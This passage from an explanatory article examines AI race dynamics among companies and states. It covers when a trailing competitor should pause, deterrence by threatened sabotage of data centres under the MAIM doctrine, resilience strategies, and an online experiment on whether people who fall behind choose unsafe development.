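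How the winner would treat the loser matters as much as the odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region", in which companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that sharing enough of the prize removes this region, for example through windfall clauses, which are promises to share exceptionally large profits. In the table, such a promise could move a follower from the last column towards the middle one. But this works only if the follower believes the winner will keep its promise once nobody can force it to.

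Stopping also conflicts with staying ready to copy the leader. The faster the follower could catch up by secretly restarting, the riskier it is for the leader to pause. The post suggests that the follower could handicap itself to reassure the leader, but a follower that gives up its chips can no longer catch up if the leader breaks the agreement.

When there are several followers, all of them have to stop to give the leader much more time. If the company in third place stops while the one in second place keeps racing, the leader has little more time than before.

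In May 2026 the post's author added that they mostly no longer agreed with it. They thought AI might improve too suddenly for the two sides to respond to each other in this way, and a short pause seemed far from enough to make AI safe. The second objection matters a lot in the example, because if a pause cut the danger by only one percentage point, a follower with a 5% chance of winning would never gain by stopping, even if losing was worth 60 to it.

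A reader raised another objection, that a superintelligent AI might have its own interests and should count as a new player in the game. The post allows for one such case, in which the AI kills everyone. If other outcomes are possible, a follower would have to consider what to expect from the AI as well as from the leader.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that can't catch up in time might slow the leader down instead. In the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can deter any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

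Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarises an argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. They will therefore stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres, or with physical attacks on its chips and power supplies. On this argument, a leader that expects such attacks has less reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

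Sabotage gives the follower more time in the test for safe waiting. Suppose again that the follower needs six months and the leader needs only four. If the follower attacks in month three and delays the leader by three months, it catches up with a month to spare. If the attack delays the leader by only one month, the follower is still too late.

The follower first has to notice the leader's attempt. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a US institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, says that deterrence by sabotage assumes there is a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. Large data centres are easy to see today, but the blogger Zvi warns in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that this could change if a country accepts less efficient training to keep it secret. A data centre's size also doesn't reveal what people are training in it.

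AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI, and that military cyber units' job includes preparing attacks on rival technology. It also expects Chinese analysts to be as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This makes a rival more likely to notice the leader's progress, but doesn't make its politicians more likely to accept the analysts' warning in time. In the example, a follower that learns of the leader's progress after two months has only a month to decide whether to attack.

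Timing also affects how much an attack achieves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think well-resourced sabotage could delay a project by months. Zvi is less sure, and expects human sabotage and cyberattacks to get harder as AI takes over more of the work and companies improve their defences. A delay of a few months could still be enough for a follower that is close behind, but it would only postpone the problem for one that is years behind.

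The threat also has to be believable. Each side must expect the other to take superintelligence seriously and to attack, and must expect the attack to either work or lead to total war. Zvi notes that North Korea developed nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A government might hesitate even longer over AI, since nobody can say exactly when a system becomes decisive.

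Attacks could also escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose limiting this risk with agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities. Missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres could still start a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because chips and training methods keep improving. It finds that both deterrence and an unrestrained race risk nuclear escalation, but reaches no conclusion on which is worse.

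Mueller points out that a state can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Secret attacks might seem safer, but states may therefore be tempted to launch them even when a leader isn't seeking dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats to sabotage AI "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers, which considers them self-defence. They could be both, depending on whether the leader really was seeking dominance.

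A follower can also gain time without attacking anyone by making itself harder to defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient, and their reasoning also applies to a follower. If stronger defences increased the time the leader needed to gain a decisive advantage from four months to eight, a follower that needed six months to catch up could safely wait. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

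Another RAND report suggests that countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI could also pull ahead later if they are more resilient to AI-related disasters than the winner. This helps only if the winner's initial lead isn't decisive. But unlike the threat of sabotage, resilience doesn't depend on what the leader believes, just as a nuclear stockpile would have protected the United States if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first.

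### Do people who fall behind wait?

People may not act on the theory of when a follower should wait. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner got a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

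Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was zero for a player who had always chosen the safe option and rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

This makes coming second attractive when the maximum risk is high. Suppose your rival always chooses the unsafe option. If you do the same, you tie, and with a maximum risk of 90% you can expect only 6.8 points (100 points are worth £2). If you choose the safe option once and the unsafe one afterwards, you finish half a step behind, avoid the risk and can expect 16.6 points. With a maximum risk of 60%, you can expect 27.2 points from a tie, so it is better not to fall behind.

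The table compares what people did from the second round on with the stable strategies in the experimenters' simplified model.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Stable strategy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | Start unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | Start unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | Start safe, then copy the rival |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also found no sign that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task made more unsafe choices. People were somewhat less careful when the maximum was 10%, but the experimenters added that version later, and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis allowed for such differences between the groups, the effect of the maximum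 risk was no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last choice mattered most. The estimates imply that if someone would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option, an unsafe last choice by the rival raised that chance to between 65% and 70%.

The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each person's first choice. When a player had just chosen the unsafe option and the rival the safe one, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Across all these situations combined, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

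The experimenters had not planned these comparisons in advance. They also warn that the results don't prove one round's choice caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people don't wait when they should. The best choice under the model changed between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour didn't. Not all the unsafe choices at 90% were mistakes, though, because a player behind a reckless rival could keep choosing the unsafe option at no risk as long as they didn't catch up.

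Players also couldn't stop, copy the leader or buy its technology, as a real follower in AI could. More importantly, the danger threatened only whoever won or tied, so a player could escape it by coming second. But a company or country that lets a reckless rival win the race to advanced AI may suffer the disaster too.
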